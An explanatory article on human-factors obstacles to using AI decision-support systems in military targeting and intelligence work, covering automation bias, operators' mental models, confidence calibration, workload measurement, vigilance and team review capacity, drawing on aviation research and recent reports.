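# Human-factors obstacles to working with AI decision-support systems in the military

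## What a decision-support system does and what its operator must do

A military decision-support system is software that gathers information, analyses it or recommends what to do, and leaves a person to accept, change or reject the result. Armed forces use such software to merge sensor feeds, find vehicles in satellite images, rank possible targets and draft intelligence reports. How well this works depends partly on the software and partly on the person. Human-factors researchers, who study how the design of equipment and tasks affects the people who use them, have studied automation for more than four decades, with much of the work on pilots. They have repeatedly found that automation removes some of a person's work and adds new work, which people often do badly.

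In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways illustrate the new work with an invented case. Intelligence analysts ask a system to find and rank targets in their area. The software combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by civilians who have noticed unusual military movements. It returns a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of harm to nearby civilians for each target. A targeting analyst picks one target and requests strike options. When new intelligence indicates that the target is preparing to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the forces already in position. The revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer must then weigh the risk that the target escapes against the greater risk to civilians.

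Choosing is only part of the analyst's job in this scene, and all of the tasks compete for the same few minutes. The analyst has to understand the output. A confidence of 80 percent could mean that the vehicles are probably military, that they are probably at that spot, or that they are probably still there, and each reading calls for a different response. The analyst also has to check the output by opening the images and intercepts and finding out whether three reports come from three sources or repeat the same one. Meanwhile, someone must keep watch on friendly units, civilian traffic and anything the software did not flag. The analyst then has to make the decision, and if the system goes down or its list turns out to be nonsense, the analyst has to build the picture by hand.

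An operator, in this literature, is anyone who uses or supervises a decision-support system, from the analyst who reads its output to the commander who approves a strike. Engineers have long called this kind of oversight supervisory control. According to the glossary of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report that the US Air Force Research Laboratory requested, the person in supervisory control sets the goals, monitors whether operations are going as they should, and diagnoses and intervenes when they are not. Decision support adds a safeguard, at least in principle, because nothing happens until the person acts.

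US policy relies on that safeguard. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems. They attribute this gap to a presumption that these systems preserve human judgment. They think the presumption is wrong because the software has already framed the decision by the time a person reaches it. An operator never gets to judge a target that the software left off its list. They support this with argument rather than measurement, but experiments can test how much judgment operators actually exercise over such output.

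### Automation and AI

The National Academies base their definition of automation partly on the work of the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who in 1997 called it a machine's execution of a function that a person used to carry out. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation authority's design standard, uses nearly the same wording. On this definition, what counts as automation changes over time. A spreadsheet that adds up fuel stocks once counted, though few people would call it automation today. The handover from person to machine matters for human factors because the person who used to do the task, and learned things by doing it, now does something else.

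AI is meant to supply intellectual abilities like those of people, such as reasoning or learning from experience. The National Academies committee used the term more modestly, for "highly capable automation directed at highly perceptual and cognitive tasks". If AI is a kind of automation, findings about autopilots and alarm systems are also evidence about AI until someone shows otherwise. The committee acknowledged that many of its findings rest on that older research, and it called for more work where AI has features that other automation lacks, such as behaviour that comes from training data instead of written rules.

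Decision support is not synonymous with automation or machine learning. An autopilot is automation, but it falls outside the definition of decision support because it flies the aircraft itself instead of helping a person decide. A planning tool that applies fixed rules is decision support even though it uses no machine learning.

### The four stages

A system that "helps with targeting" could be a map display or a program that chooses which bomb to use. To distinguish such systems, human-factors researchers mostly use the scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It divides a task into four stages and rates how much of the work the machine does at each stage.

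Information acquisition is collecting and registering data, such as by pointing a camera, pulling in feeds, and sorting them by place and time. Information analysis is working out what the data mean, for instance that a shape in an image is a missile launcher or that two intercepts concern the same unit. Decision selection is choosing among possible actions, such as which target to strike and with what. Action implementation is carrying out the choice.

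In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had ranked automation on a single scale of ten levels. The stages allow a finer description, because a system can do nearly everything at one stage and nothing at the next. At the decision-selection stage, for example, software might list every option, narrow the list to a few, recommend one, or act on one unless somebody objects in time. A system's degree of automation therefore rises when the software moves into later stages or does more of the work at any one stage. A program that marks vehicles on a map has a low degree of automation, while one that presents a single target already paired with a weapon has a much higher degree, although a person makes the final choice in both cases.

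Parasuraman and his co-authors meant the scheme as a tool for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Their premise was that automation changes people's work rather than merely replacing it. Designers using the scheme first judge a proposed split of work by its effect on the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. They then consider factors such as the system's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. This order makes sense if a reliable system can still produce bad results through its effect on the operator.

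Three kinds of tool now in military use fit on the stages roughly as follows.

| Stage | Data-fusion and targeting platform | System that scores people or places as targets | Chatbot that drafts intelligence reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Merges feeds and databases | Pulls records on each person or place | Retrieves documents, if it has access to them |
| Information analysis | Detects objects, proposes possible targets | Computes the score | Summarises and interprets |
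| Decision selection | Matches munitions to targets | Enters through the cut-off score | Enters if the user asks for advice |
| Action implementation | People order and carry out the strike | People order and carry out the strike | Writes the text, which a person sends |

The best-documented targeting platform is the US military's Maven Smart System, which has more than 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Its inputs include intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Defense One (2026) describes its three core functions as generating targets, matching munitions with them and assessing the damage after a strike. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) adds that users can do all this without switching systems. This is convenient, but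 damage assessment is also information analysis, and an operator who learns the result of a strike only through the platform that proposed the target has no separate source for learning how often the platform is wrong.

A target-scoring system estimates how likely it is that a person or building is what the military is looking for. An officer sets a cut-off score, and an analyst reviews only the cases above it. Because the analyst never sees the cases below it, the cut-off does part of the selecting, and a system that would otherwise only provide analysis helps choose targets. The cut-off also determines how many cases the analyst has to review. The officer and the analyst may never meet.

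Chatbots, too, are used mainly at the analysis stage. CBS News quotes a source familiar with the military use of Anthropic's model Claude, who says its main task is to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, summarise them and bring up what is relevant, while people still run the targeting. This account comes from one unnamed source, and analysis is less separate from targeting than it suggests, because what a summary includes or omits affects what the next reader knows. In the case of a false report on a Chinese ship's cargo, which Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel* relays from CNN, the analyst used a chatbot to interpret the intelligence and then used AI again to write it up in the standard format. Another operator who takes such an analysis as raw information may not know that AI helped produce it.

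Critics of such schemes, including the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, have objected that levels of automation lack a scientific basis, fix the division of work in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. The National Academies side with two defenders, David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who answer that levels can change from moment to moment, give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, and let researchers connect automation to its effects on people. A narrower objection, that models built on how an individual processes information may not describe what operators do in complex systems, is harder to answer. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, agree with him on this point and on the need to move research from constrained, artificial tasks to real operating environments. The objection matters for a military headquarters, which is a highly complex working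 environment. The stages are good for describing what a piece of software does, but it is less certain that they predict how well a staff will work with it.

### What goes wrong for the people

The Air Force Research Laboratory asked the National Academies for help because it worried about the state of the research behind its future systems. An 11-member committee started work in May 2021 and had nine months to finish. The introductory chapter of its report lists the problems that automation is known to cause for people who work with it, and the National Academies say these problems also apply to AI.

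The list begins with confusion. Operators often have a poor mental model, which is their working idea of what the system does, on what inputs, and when it fails. Long experience does not reliably correct this, because automation is complicated and much of how it works is hidden. Under the same heading, the committee notes that workload, the demand on a person's limited attention and time, often rises when people do a task through a machine instead of directly. People also grow bored or turn to other jobs while the automation runs smoothly, then face a sudden burst of work they can't handle. The committee calls this an irony of automation, after a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge.

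The next problem is the loss of situation awareness, the ability to perceive what is going on, understand what it means and project what will happen next. People who oversee an automated system have less of it than people who do the task by hand. They are "out of the loop", meaning that they are slower to notice that something has gone wrong and slower to work out what it is. The committee treats the lost awareness and the slow response as one problem, but they are worth separating because an analyst can lose track of the situation for weeks with no visible effect until the system fails.

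Correct recommendations improve people's performance, but wrong ones make people more likely to commit the same error than if they had decided alone. Researchers call the underlying tendency automation bias, and it can weaken oversight. Suppose a system is wrong in 10 percent of cases. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten of those errors, errors remain in 1 percent of all cases. If the recommendations sway the reviewer, who then catches only half, errors remain in 5 percent, while the organisation still believes that it has two independent checks.

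The last problem on the list is the decay of manual skill. People who no longer do a task get worse at it, and newcomers who have only supervised the system may never learn to do the task themselves. In war, an enemy will try to disable or corrupt the system with cyber attacks, and to change tactics faster than the automation can follow. The committee expected the loss of skill to do the most harm when either of these succeeds.

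These problems can make one another worse. An analyst who does not know that the confidence figure on the target list ignores the age of the imagery has no reason to look harder at entries based on old pictures, and a full queue leaves no time to check any entry closely. Each source left unopened also means the analyst knows less about the area beyond what the list contains. The analyst then has little to compare a wrong entry against, and little to start from if the system goes down. Software that performs well can add to the problem. The National Academies cite Endsley's "automation conundrum", in which operators become less likely to have the critical information, and less able to take over, as automation grows more extensive and more reliable. They also note that automation frees people to do other tasks, which draws their attention away from supervising it. The committee traces low awareness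 to poor monitoring, thin feedback from the system and weaker engagement, which fits the middle of this chain of effects. The chain as a whole is an inference from separate findings, and no single experiment on the committee's list established it from end to end.

The same chapter's assessment of AI is now dated. The committee found that AI software was brittle outside its training data, unreliable at recognising objects in noisy scenes and at handling ordinary language, and prone to hidden biases, and that it had no grasp of cause and effect. It concluded in 2021, before the general release of ChatGPT, that AI would remain inadequate in most novel situations for the foreseeable future. ExecutiveGov reports that US military personnel can now use models from OpenAI, xAI and Google on the Pentagon's portal, GenAI.mil.

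The committee used its verdict on AI to explain why people would have to stay involved, but the list of human problems does not automatically fail if that verdict does not hold. The problems require only a system that is sometimes wrong and a person who has to notice, and on Endsley's account a better system makes noticing harder. The evidence is a weaker point, because most of the studies behind the list predate 2020 and many are about pilots, who supervise a machine whose correct behaviour is fairly well defined. Their findings may apply only in part to an intelligence analyst reading a fluent, well-organised and possibly false report.

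## Why operators misunderstand the systems they use

An operator has to predict what a system will do next and when it will be wrong. Both predictions come from the operator's mental model of the system, which can leave out most of the engineering. According to Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, for example, pilots need to know how the automation gets its information, what it controls and what targets it is set to reach. This knowledge is only a framework, because the settings change during a flight. An analyst with a target list would need to know which feeds the software reads, how old the data is, what counts as a match and which filters are on.

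Training gives operators an initial mental model of the system, usually from textbook cases. Displays show them some of what the system is doing, and they infer the rest from how it behaves. These sources mostly reflect ordinary situations, so operators can use a system competently every day while misunderstanding how it works. The misunderstanding becomes apparent when the system changes mode without their noticing, relies on an input they cannot see, or operates in conditions where it is no longer reliable.

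### Pilots and the flight-management computer

The most detailed evidence comes from airliners. A flight-management computer steers the aircraft along a route the pilots type in. It has many modes, which are settings that change how it responds to the same input. Mode confusion occurs when pilots believe one mode is active while the aircraft is flying in another.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, surveyed 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline and received 135 replies. About two-thirds of respondents agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. About half of the respondents with less than 1,200 hours of line experience reported such gaps in understanding, as did at least a quarter of those with more. Pilots who had problems to report may have been more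 likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often.

In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started descending, it stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots while the pilots tried to work out why. Once they started the descent themselves, the computer made the aircraft dive at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path. The computer was following its rules correctly, but it was using the old cruise altitude, which the pilots had forgotten.

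Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learn to fly the aircraft in a simulator. The crews picked up the basic operations within about three sessions, but in the last sessions they still had trouble explaining how the parts of the system worked together. Some could describe what the automatic throttle did during a normal take-off but could not apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

The two researchers designed an experiment around these trouble spots. Twenty pilots each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service, and six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, while more than 14 fell short on seven less routine ones.

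One of these tasks was to describe how they would abort a take-off at 40 knots. Until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the automatic throttle drives the engines towards take-off thrust, so a pilot who pulls the throttle levers back must also disconnect the automatic throttle, or it will push the levers forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left that step out of their descriptions, and one of the four who included it did not know what it was for. Two pilots said they would hold the levers back by hand just in case. That might have worked, but Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not expect the levers to move would think of it in time.

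Later in the flight, the experimenters cut the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The guidance symbols disappeared from the display the pilots were looking at, but some pilots took several minutes to notice. Designers had relied on the disappearance of a symbol as the warning, but people are slow to notice when something is missing.

Experience reduced slips more than it improved understanding. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering new values, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Yet the groups differed markedly on only three of the tasks. Sarter and Woods explain that pilots settle on a few methods that work and seldom meet situations that would expose gaps in their knowledge. When they do, the display gives them little feedback. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards. If that is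 common, surveys will understate the problem, since pilots cannot report gaps they are unaware of.

The US Federal Aviation Administration reached similar conclusions in *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996). It had set up a team after the crew and autopilot of an Airbus A300-600 took conflicting actions and the plane crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994, killing 264 people. The team reviewed accident reports and research, and met airlines, manufacturers and pilots' associations. Its advisers included people from Ohio State University, where Sarter and Woods worked, so the two bodies of work are not fully independent.

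The FAA team concluded that crews who do not understand the automation are likely to make up their own explanation of it from what they have seen, and that this explanation is sometimes wrong. The team was especially concerned about mode changes that no pilot had commanded. On some Boeing aircraft, the computer switches from holding the path to holding the speed if the aircraft strays too far from its planned speed during a descent. A few letters on a display indicate the change, and the aircraft will then probably miss its next altitude restriction. A similar change contributed to the stall of an Airbus A310 over Paris-Orly in September 1994.

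Many pilots also believed that the automation would never take the aircraft outside its normal speed range, though on some aircraft it could. Some airlines gave little or no training on the vertical modes, which pilots found hardest. Kathy Abbott, the team's co-chair, said that most pilots learned to handle automation on the job and needed about a year of flying to become competent, according to Learmount, a journalist who covered the report.

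Even so, the FAA team found that automated airliners generally had a better safety record than the previous generation. Operators can misunderstand a system in important ways and still do better with it than without it, at least when the system is reliable and dangerous combinations are rare.

Analysts can run into the same kinds of confusion. If the previous shift limited a target search to vehicles seen in the last six hours, an empty patch of map could mean that there are no vehicles or that there are no recent pictures, and the screen doesn't show which. The analyst is in some ways worse off than the pilot, because a crew whose aircraft fails to descend finds out within minutes that something is wrong, while an analyst may never learn about a vehicle that the filter hid.

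### What machine learning changes

The flight-management computer followed written rules, so a pilot with the manual and enough time could have worked out why it stayed at cruising altitude. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples and often has no readable rules to look up. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) points out that even the developers may not know which features of a situation the model uses. A classifier trained mainly on pictures of missile launchers in open desert could be relying partly on the sand. It would pass every test in the desert, and its users would have no reason to suspect a problem until they moved it to a forest.

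Users have to infer an AI system's limits from the cases they happen to see, and they do this poorly. Endsley cites 2021 work by Druce and colleagues, who found that people readily adopt very inaccurate ideas of how AI systems work and resist correction.

Similar cases are also a less dependable guide to what an AI system will do, because a small change in a scene can make a bigger difference to the answer than people expect. A classifier typically computes a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score, so when "truck" and "launcher" are nearly tied, a little haze can switch one to the other. A rule with a cut-off can flip in the same way, but an operator can find out where the cut-off is. Endsley cites a survey of adversarial attacks, in which somebody alters an input on purpose to make a model fail. An enemy who does this understands the system's failures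 better than the operator does, and the National Academies committee warned that a military opponent might try to exploit such weaknesses.

An update can also make a correct mental model wrong. This happened even with rule-based software at the airline Sarter and Woods surveyed, which used three slightly different versions of the flight-management program at once. In 54 of the pilots' reports, the computer had rejected entries because of these differences. The pilots were often short of time, and the message "Invalid Entry" did not help them find the right format. Some of these cases contributed to aircraft missing their assigned altitudes.

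Those pilots got an error message, but after an update to a learned model, the same picture may receive a different label without any sign on the screen that the model has changed. Endsley is mainly concerned about systems that keep learning while people use them. Many models stay fixed until the developer releases a new version, which gives an organisation a chance to warn its users. It is less clear what the warning should contain, because the developer has no list of changed rules and can only test the old and new versions on the same cases.

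### When 90 percent does not mean 90 percent

A confidence score looks like a way around all this. If the software attaches a reliable probability to each answer, the operator does not need to know how it arrived there. For this to work, the scores have to be calibrated, meaning that among all the answers marked with a confidence of *p*, a fraction *p* are correct:

P(correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*

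Suppose a system marks 100 identifications as 90 percent certain, but only 70 are correct. An operator who trusts the label expects 10 errors and gets 30. If the operator skips checks on these identifications because one error in ten is tolerable, they unknowingly accept three in ten.

An operator could check a system's accuracy by comparing its judgments with confirmed outcomes. A system that is right 90 percent of the time will make five or more errors in 20 independent cases only about 4 percent of the time, while one that is right 70 percent of the time will do so about 76 percent of the time. Twenty confirmed outcomes would therefore often be enough to raise suspicion that a system is less accurate than believed. In intelligence work, however, that many confirmed outcomes can be hard to get, since nobody may ever visit the site to see what was there.

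A confidence score can also be accurate on average but too high for the terrain where the operator is working. For example, a system might assign 90 percent confidence to 100 identifications, 80 from familiar terrain and 20 from terrain that was rare in its training data. If 78 of the first group and 12 of the second are correct, the score is accurate overall, with 90 correct out of 100. But a unit deployed to the unfamiliar terrain would get eight errors in 20 identifications when it expected two. A calibration figure from the manufacturer's test set would not reveal this, so the unit would need to know what terrain the test covered.

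A confidence score can be well calibrated and still not help an operator decide which answers to check. Suppose two systems each get 70 out of 100 answers right. The first marks every answer 70 percent, which is perfectly calibrated. The second marks 50 answers 96 percent and the other 50 answers 44 percent, and it is also perfectly calibrated. An analyst who has time to check 50 answers, and who catches every error in them, would find about 15 of the 30 errors with the first system. With the second, the analyst would find 28 by checking the answers marked 44 percent. The second system has better discrimination, which is the researchers' term for how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones.

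### What users think a language model knows

Chatbots usually answer in prose, without a confidence score. The model assigns probabilities to possible answers internally, but the reader sees only the text and has to judge from its wording how far to believe it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2024) measured how well people make this judgment on multiple-choice and short-answer questions.

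Researchers compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, and called the difference the calibration gap. They also measured the discrimination gap, which is the difference between how well people and models could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. People tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were when they saw the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

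When Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations to better reflect the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. Some of the information people lacked was therefore already in the system but missing from its default explanations. This change can help only to the extent that the internal confidence is accurate, and it may be wrong on unfamiliar material. The study also used questions with known answers, whereas the answer to an intelligence question is often unknown when someone must act on it.

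The length of a draft may still mislead staffs that use chatbots to write reports. A long, well-organised draft used to be some evidence that a person had spent time on the subject, but a chatbot can produce one in seconds from a single weak source.

### Does a more capable system have to be harder to understand?

Endsley thinks that progress in AI tends to make these problems worse. She sets out five "ironies", after Bainbridge's paper of 1983:

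1. AI is still not that intelligent, so people have to make up for what it lacks.
2. The more intelligent and adaptive it becomes, the less people are able to understand it.
3. The more capable it is, the worse people become at compensating for its shortcomings, partly because they do not realise that they have lost track of the situation.
4. The more intelligent it is, the more obscure its limits and biases are, and the harder it is to know when to use it.
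5. The more naturally it communicates, the less able people are to judge how trustworthy it is.

The first of Endsley's ironies is the most dated. Its main example is the ChatGPT of early 2023, which she described as able only to rephrase the information it had and predict the next words. Much of that description does not fit later models. By her reasoning, however, more intelligent models should make the other ironies stronger.

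Of the five ironies of AI that Endsley describes, the fifth has the most direct support. It holds that the more naturally an AI communicates, the harder it is for people to judge how far to trust it. People normally judge information by its source, its age and whether other reports contradict it, but a chatbot can merge all of this into one confident paragraph. Endsley cites a January 2023 test in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 topics known for misinformation. That rate is little evidence about current models. However, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. This finding is about how readers respond to text, so it does not depend on the model being bad.

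The claim that intelligence itself reduces understanding is weaker. Endsley bases it on research on automation and on the opacity of machine learning, but presents no experiment that varies a system's capability and measures how well people understand it. The airline studies suggest other causes. The flight-management computer was not intelligent, and its rules were open to inspection, yet experienced pilots misunderstood it because it had many interacting modes, switched between them with little notice and displayed its state badly. A more capable system could have fewer modes. If the software interprets requests correctly, an analyst can ask for "vehicles near the bridge since dawn" instead of using a menu of filters that could be misread.

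Endsley argues that displays and explanations designed for the user can partly offset the ironies. In an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, she called herself "a cautious optimist about the future".

Greater capability probably makes a system's ordinary output easier to predict and its failures harder to predict, and an operator needs to predict both. A system that is nearly always right does what a competent person would expect, so the operator can rely on knowledge of the task instead of knowledge of the software. But the operator also has fewer failures to learn from. An analyst who checks 20 outputs a day sees about six errors a day from a system that is wrong 30 percent of the time, and about one a week from a system that is wrong 1 percent of the time. The rare errors may also have little in common with one another.

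Operators can get better results from a system whose failures they understand less well. If a system makes 30 errors in 100 cases and an operator who knows how it fails catches 20, ten remain, whereas a better system that makes only two errors leaves two even if the operator catches neither. The better system keeps this advantage as long as new cases resemble past ones. In war, an opponent who finds a decoy that the software misidentifies can use it repeatedly, and the error rate may jump from 2 percent to 50 percent in a single morning. An operator who has rarely seen the system fail would then have little reason to start checking its output.

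## How decision support adds to workload

Checking a system's output takes time even when the output is right. A tool that drafts reports or ranks targets takes over part of a job, but the operator then has to phrase the request, read the answer, trace it to its sources, deal with alerts and repair mistakes. The tool saves time only if these new tasks take less time than the old work did:

time saved = time by hand − (asking + reading + checking + share of outputs with errors × time to fix one)

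In an invented example, an analyst needs 40 minutes to write a short report by hand. With a chatbot, the analyst spends 3 minutes on the request, 5 on reading the draft and 20 on checking it against the sources. One draft in four contains an error that takes 30 minutes to fix, which adds 7.5 minutes on average. The total is 35.5 minutes, so the chatbot saves 4.5. If half the drafts contain such an error, using the chatbot takes 3 minutes longer than writing by hand. An analyst who skips the checks never finds the errors and appears to save 32 minutes, which helps explain why people under time pressure defer to the software.

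The National Academies committee warns that workload often rises when people work through a machine, and it bases this warning on publications from 1985 to 1997. Kantowitz and Campbell, who wrote about workload in automated cockpits, hold that automation does not inherently raise or lower workload and that the effect depends on the design. The invented example fits their view, since changing the error rate alone can turn a saving into a loss.

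### Measuring workload

Time spent is an incomplete measure of workload, because ten minutes of routine reading and ten minutes of deciding whether a building is a school make very different demands. Researchers therefore use several measures. Kantowitz and Campbell list people's own ratings of their workload, performance on the main task and on a secondary task, and physiological signs.

The best-known workload rating is the NASA Task Load Index. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how well they think they did, how hard they worked and how frustrated they felt. Researchers combine the six ratings into one score, usually out of 100. The index is cheap to use and measures effort that observers can't see, but a single score for a whole session can hide a peak. If the demand on an analyst is 20 for 50 minutes and 100 for the next 10, the average is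 about 33. A low score can also come from someone who has stopped checking the system's output.

To measure spare mental capacity, experimenters give people a small secondary task, such as answering messages, and treat slow or missed answers as a sign that the main task is using up their attention. But the secondary task also adds to the workload, and some people keep up with it at the expense of the main task.

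Utilisation is the share of time a person is busy, and software can log it without interrupting them. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. The paper calls utilisation a gross measure, however, because it lumps different kinds of interaction together. A log of clicks also misses the time an analyst spends looking at an image and thinking.

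A newer measure compares how quickly people decide with and without an aid. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) uses a ratio called the capacity coefficient:

C(t) = ln F_unaided(t) / ln F_aided(t)

Here F(t) is the share of decisions that people have made by time t. If they have made 50 percent by time t without the aid and 70 percent with it, the ratio is about 1.9. A value of 1 means the aid didn't change speed, and a value below 1 means that dealing with the aid slowed people down. The ratio can identify a tool that takes more attention than it saves. It can't show whether people got faster by thinking better or by checking less, so it should be used with a measure of accuracy.

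### Clumsy automation

Earl Wiener, who studied automated airliners, coined the term "clumsy automation" for automation that lightens work when there is little to do and adds to it when people are already busy. The standard example is the flight-management computer. It saves the most effort during the cruise, when the crew has time to spare. But when air traffic control assigns a different runway shortly before landing, the pilots have to type in a new approach while descending, talking on the radio and looking out for other aircraft. Wiener reported that the technology worked reliably and made flights more efficient, but also created opportunities for new and more serious errors. He thought the findings probably also applied to medicine and nuclear power.

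Extra work during a busy period does more harm than the same work during a quiet one, because it competes with tasks that can't wait. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance* warns that automation may also change how people cope with a heavy load. An experienced analyst might get through a busy hour by postponing routine reports and passing a sector to a colleague. If the software requires an answer to each item in order, the analyst loses that option.

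Unusual conditions tend to produce more alerts because they bring both more events and more false alarms. *Intelligent monitoring and anomaly detection for power service processes* (2026) reports a stress test of an AI system that looks for anomalies in an electricity supplier's service operations. The system produced 358 alerts a month in normal conditions and 892 when demand doubled. When demand tripled, it produced 1,847, so the people handling the alerts would have had about five times as many to read as normal. The share of real problems it detected also fell, from 96.0 to 89.6 percent.

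The researchers responded by grouping alerts that came from the same place within four hours, merging related regional alerts, and showing only high-confidence ones at peak times. They report that this left fewer than 50 alerts a day for immediate attention, which they describe as manageable. However, the number of alerts doesn't directly measure workload, and the low-confidence alerts went into a queue for later review, so some of the work was only postponed.

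A military headquarters could see a similar surge when an offensive begins. Within the same hour, sensors would pick up more movement, the software would propose more targets, and commanders would ask more questions. Messages are already a problem in such places. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) cites several studies in which military personnel did worse at their main task when they tried to follow multiple chat streams, particularly in operations centres.

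### Watching for rare failures

Quiet periods also take effort, because a person supervising a reliable system has to stay alert for a failure that rarely happens. Psychologists call this a vigilance task.

Systematic research on vigilance began during the Second World War, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on the crews of armoured vehicles. Before an engagement, much of a crew's job is to watch for an event that requires it to act. The chapter describes people as poorly suited to this, particularly after disrupted sleep, which is common among soldiers on operations.

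Joel Warm, a psychologist at the University of Cincinnati, and other researchers found that vigilance tasks are hard work. People who have just finished one rate its workload as high and report more distress and less engagement than before, and these effects grow as the task gets harder. Ultrasound measurements have also linked the decline in performance during these tasks with changes in blood flow to the brain. A utilisation log would record almost none of this, because a watcher with nothing to report presses no buttons.

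Helton and Russell (2015) describe an unsettled dispute about the cause. One explanation is that monotony leaves people with too little stimulation, and the other is that constant watching uses up specific mental resources faster than people can restore them. The high workload ratings favour the second explanation, as does an experiment in the University of Cincinnati's *The Hard Work of Vigilance Can Improve on Cue* (2003), in which warning cues reduced the mental drain and improved performance. Cues leave the watcher with even less to do between signals, so monotony alone would not obviously predict an improvement.

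Cues are harder to provide when operators must watch for the software's own mistakes. A low confidence score could serve as a cue, but it will be missing whenever the system gives a wrong answer a high score.

### How many recommendations a team can review

For a team that reviews a stream of recommendations, utilisation follows from simple arithmetic:

utilisation = arrivals per hour × hours per review / number of reviewers

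In a hypothetical team of three, each recommendation takes one reviewer 10 minutes. Twelve recommendations an hour create two hours of work, which, shared equally, keeps each reviewer busy 67 percent of the time. At 18 an hour, all three are busy the whole time. At 36 an hour, they must either cut each review to 5 minutes or fall behind by 18 recommendations every hour.

Trouble starts well before 100 percent, because recommendations do not arrive at even intervals. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes supervision as a flow of tasks through a system, and the standard mathematics of queues can be applied to the three reviewers. Suppose that recommendations arrive at random and that review times vary widely around the 10-minute average (technically, that they follow an exponential distribution). The average wait before a review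 starts is then:

| Recommendations per hour | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 67% | about 4 minutes |
| 16 | 89% | about 24 minutes |
| 17 | 94% | about 54 minutes |
| 18 | 100% | grows without limit |

These are long-run averages, and a short rush would end before the waits grew so long. But an hourly average can also understate delays within the hour. If all 12 recommendations arrive at once, each reviewer has four to get through. Utilisation for the hour is still 67 percent, but the last three recommendations wait half an hour before anyone opens them, which may be too long if a target is about to move.

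The 67 percent also includes only the time spent reviewing recommendations. The same people may have to answer a commander's questions, track friendly units and look for whatever the software missed. If those duties take even ten minutes of each hour, the team is busy 83 percent of the time, well above the 70 percent at which performance fell in the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite. Staffing plans that count only recommendations will therefore underestimate the workload.

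### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Much of the military research on workload concerns drones and missiles rather than target lists, since the Pentagon wanted one person to control several aircraft at once. Researchers estimate the limit with a formula called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore it to that level. If a drone can run unattended for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the operator can attend to five others in the meantime, and so can handle six in total.

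Cummings and Mitchell objected that the formula assumes a perfect operator, who notices every problem at once and never has two on the same day, so to speak. In reality vehicles wait, either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator has not realised that anything is wrong. They added waiting time to the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

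With 3 minutes of waiting, an operator could handle three of the same drones instead of six, since 10 / (2 + 3) + 1 = 3. Cummings and Mitchell meant this as an upper limit rather than a prediction. The formula is hard to use in advance because waiting time depends on how many vehicles the operator already has.

They measured waiting in a simulation in which each operator supervised four drones attacking air defences. Nine of the 12 participants were officers or officer cadets, and none had operated drones in service. Each flew two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Each participant used one of four versions of a scheduling aid: a table of text, a graphical timeline, a timeline with advice, or a timeline on which the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

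The version with advice was meant to lower workload. It marked periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested moving a strike to another time. Each suggestion fixed one clash but sometimes created another. Operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones, and problems piled up late in the session. In the busier session, they left drones waiting in the queue significantly longer than operators of the automatic-firing version. Overall, their queues were as long as those of people who had only the table.

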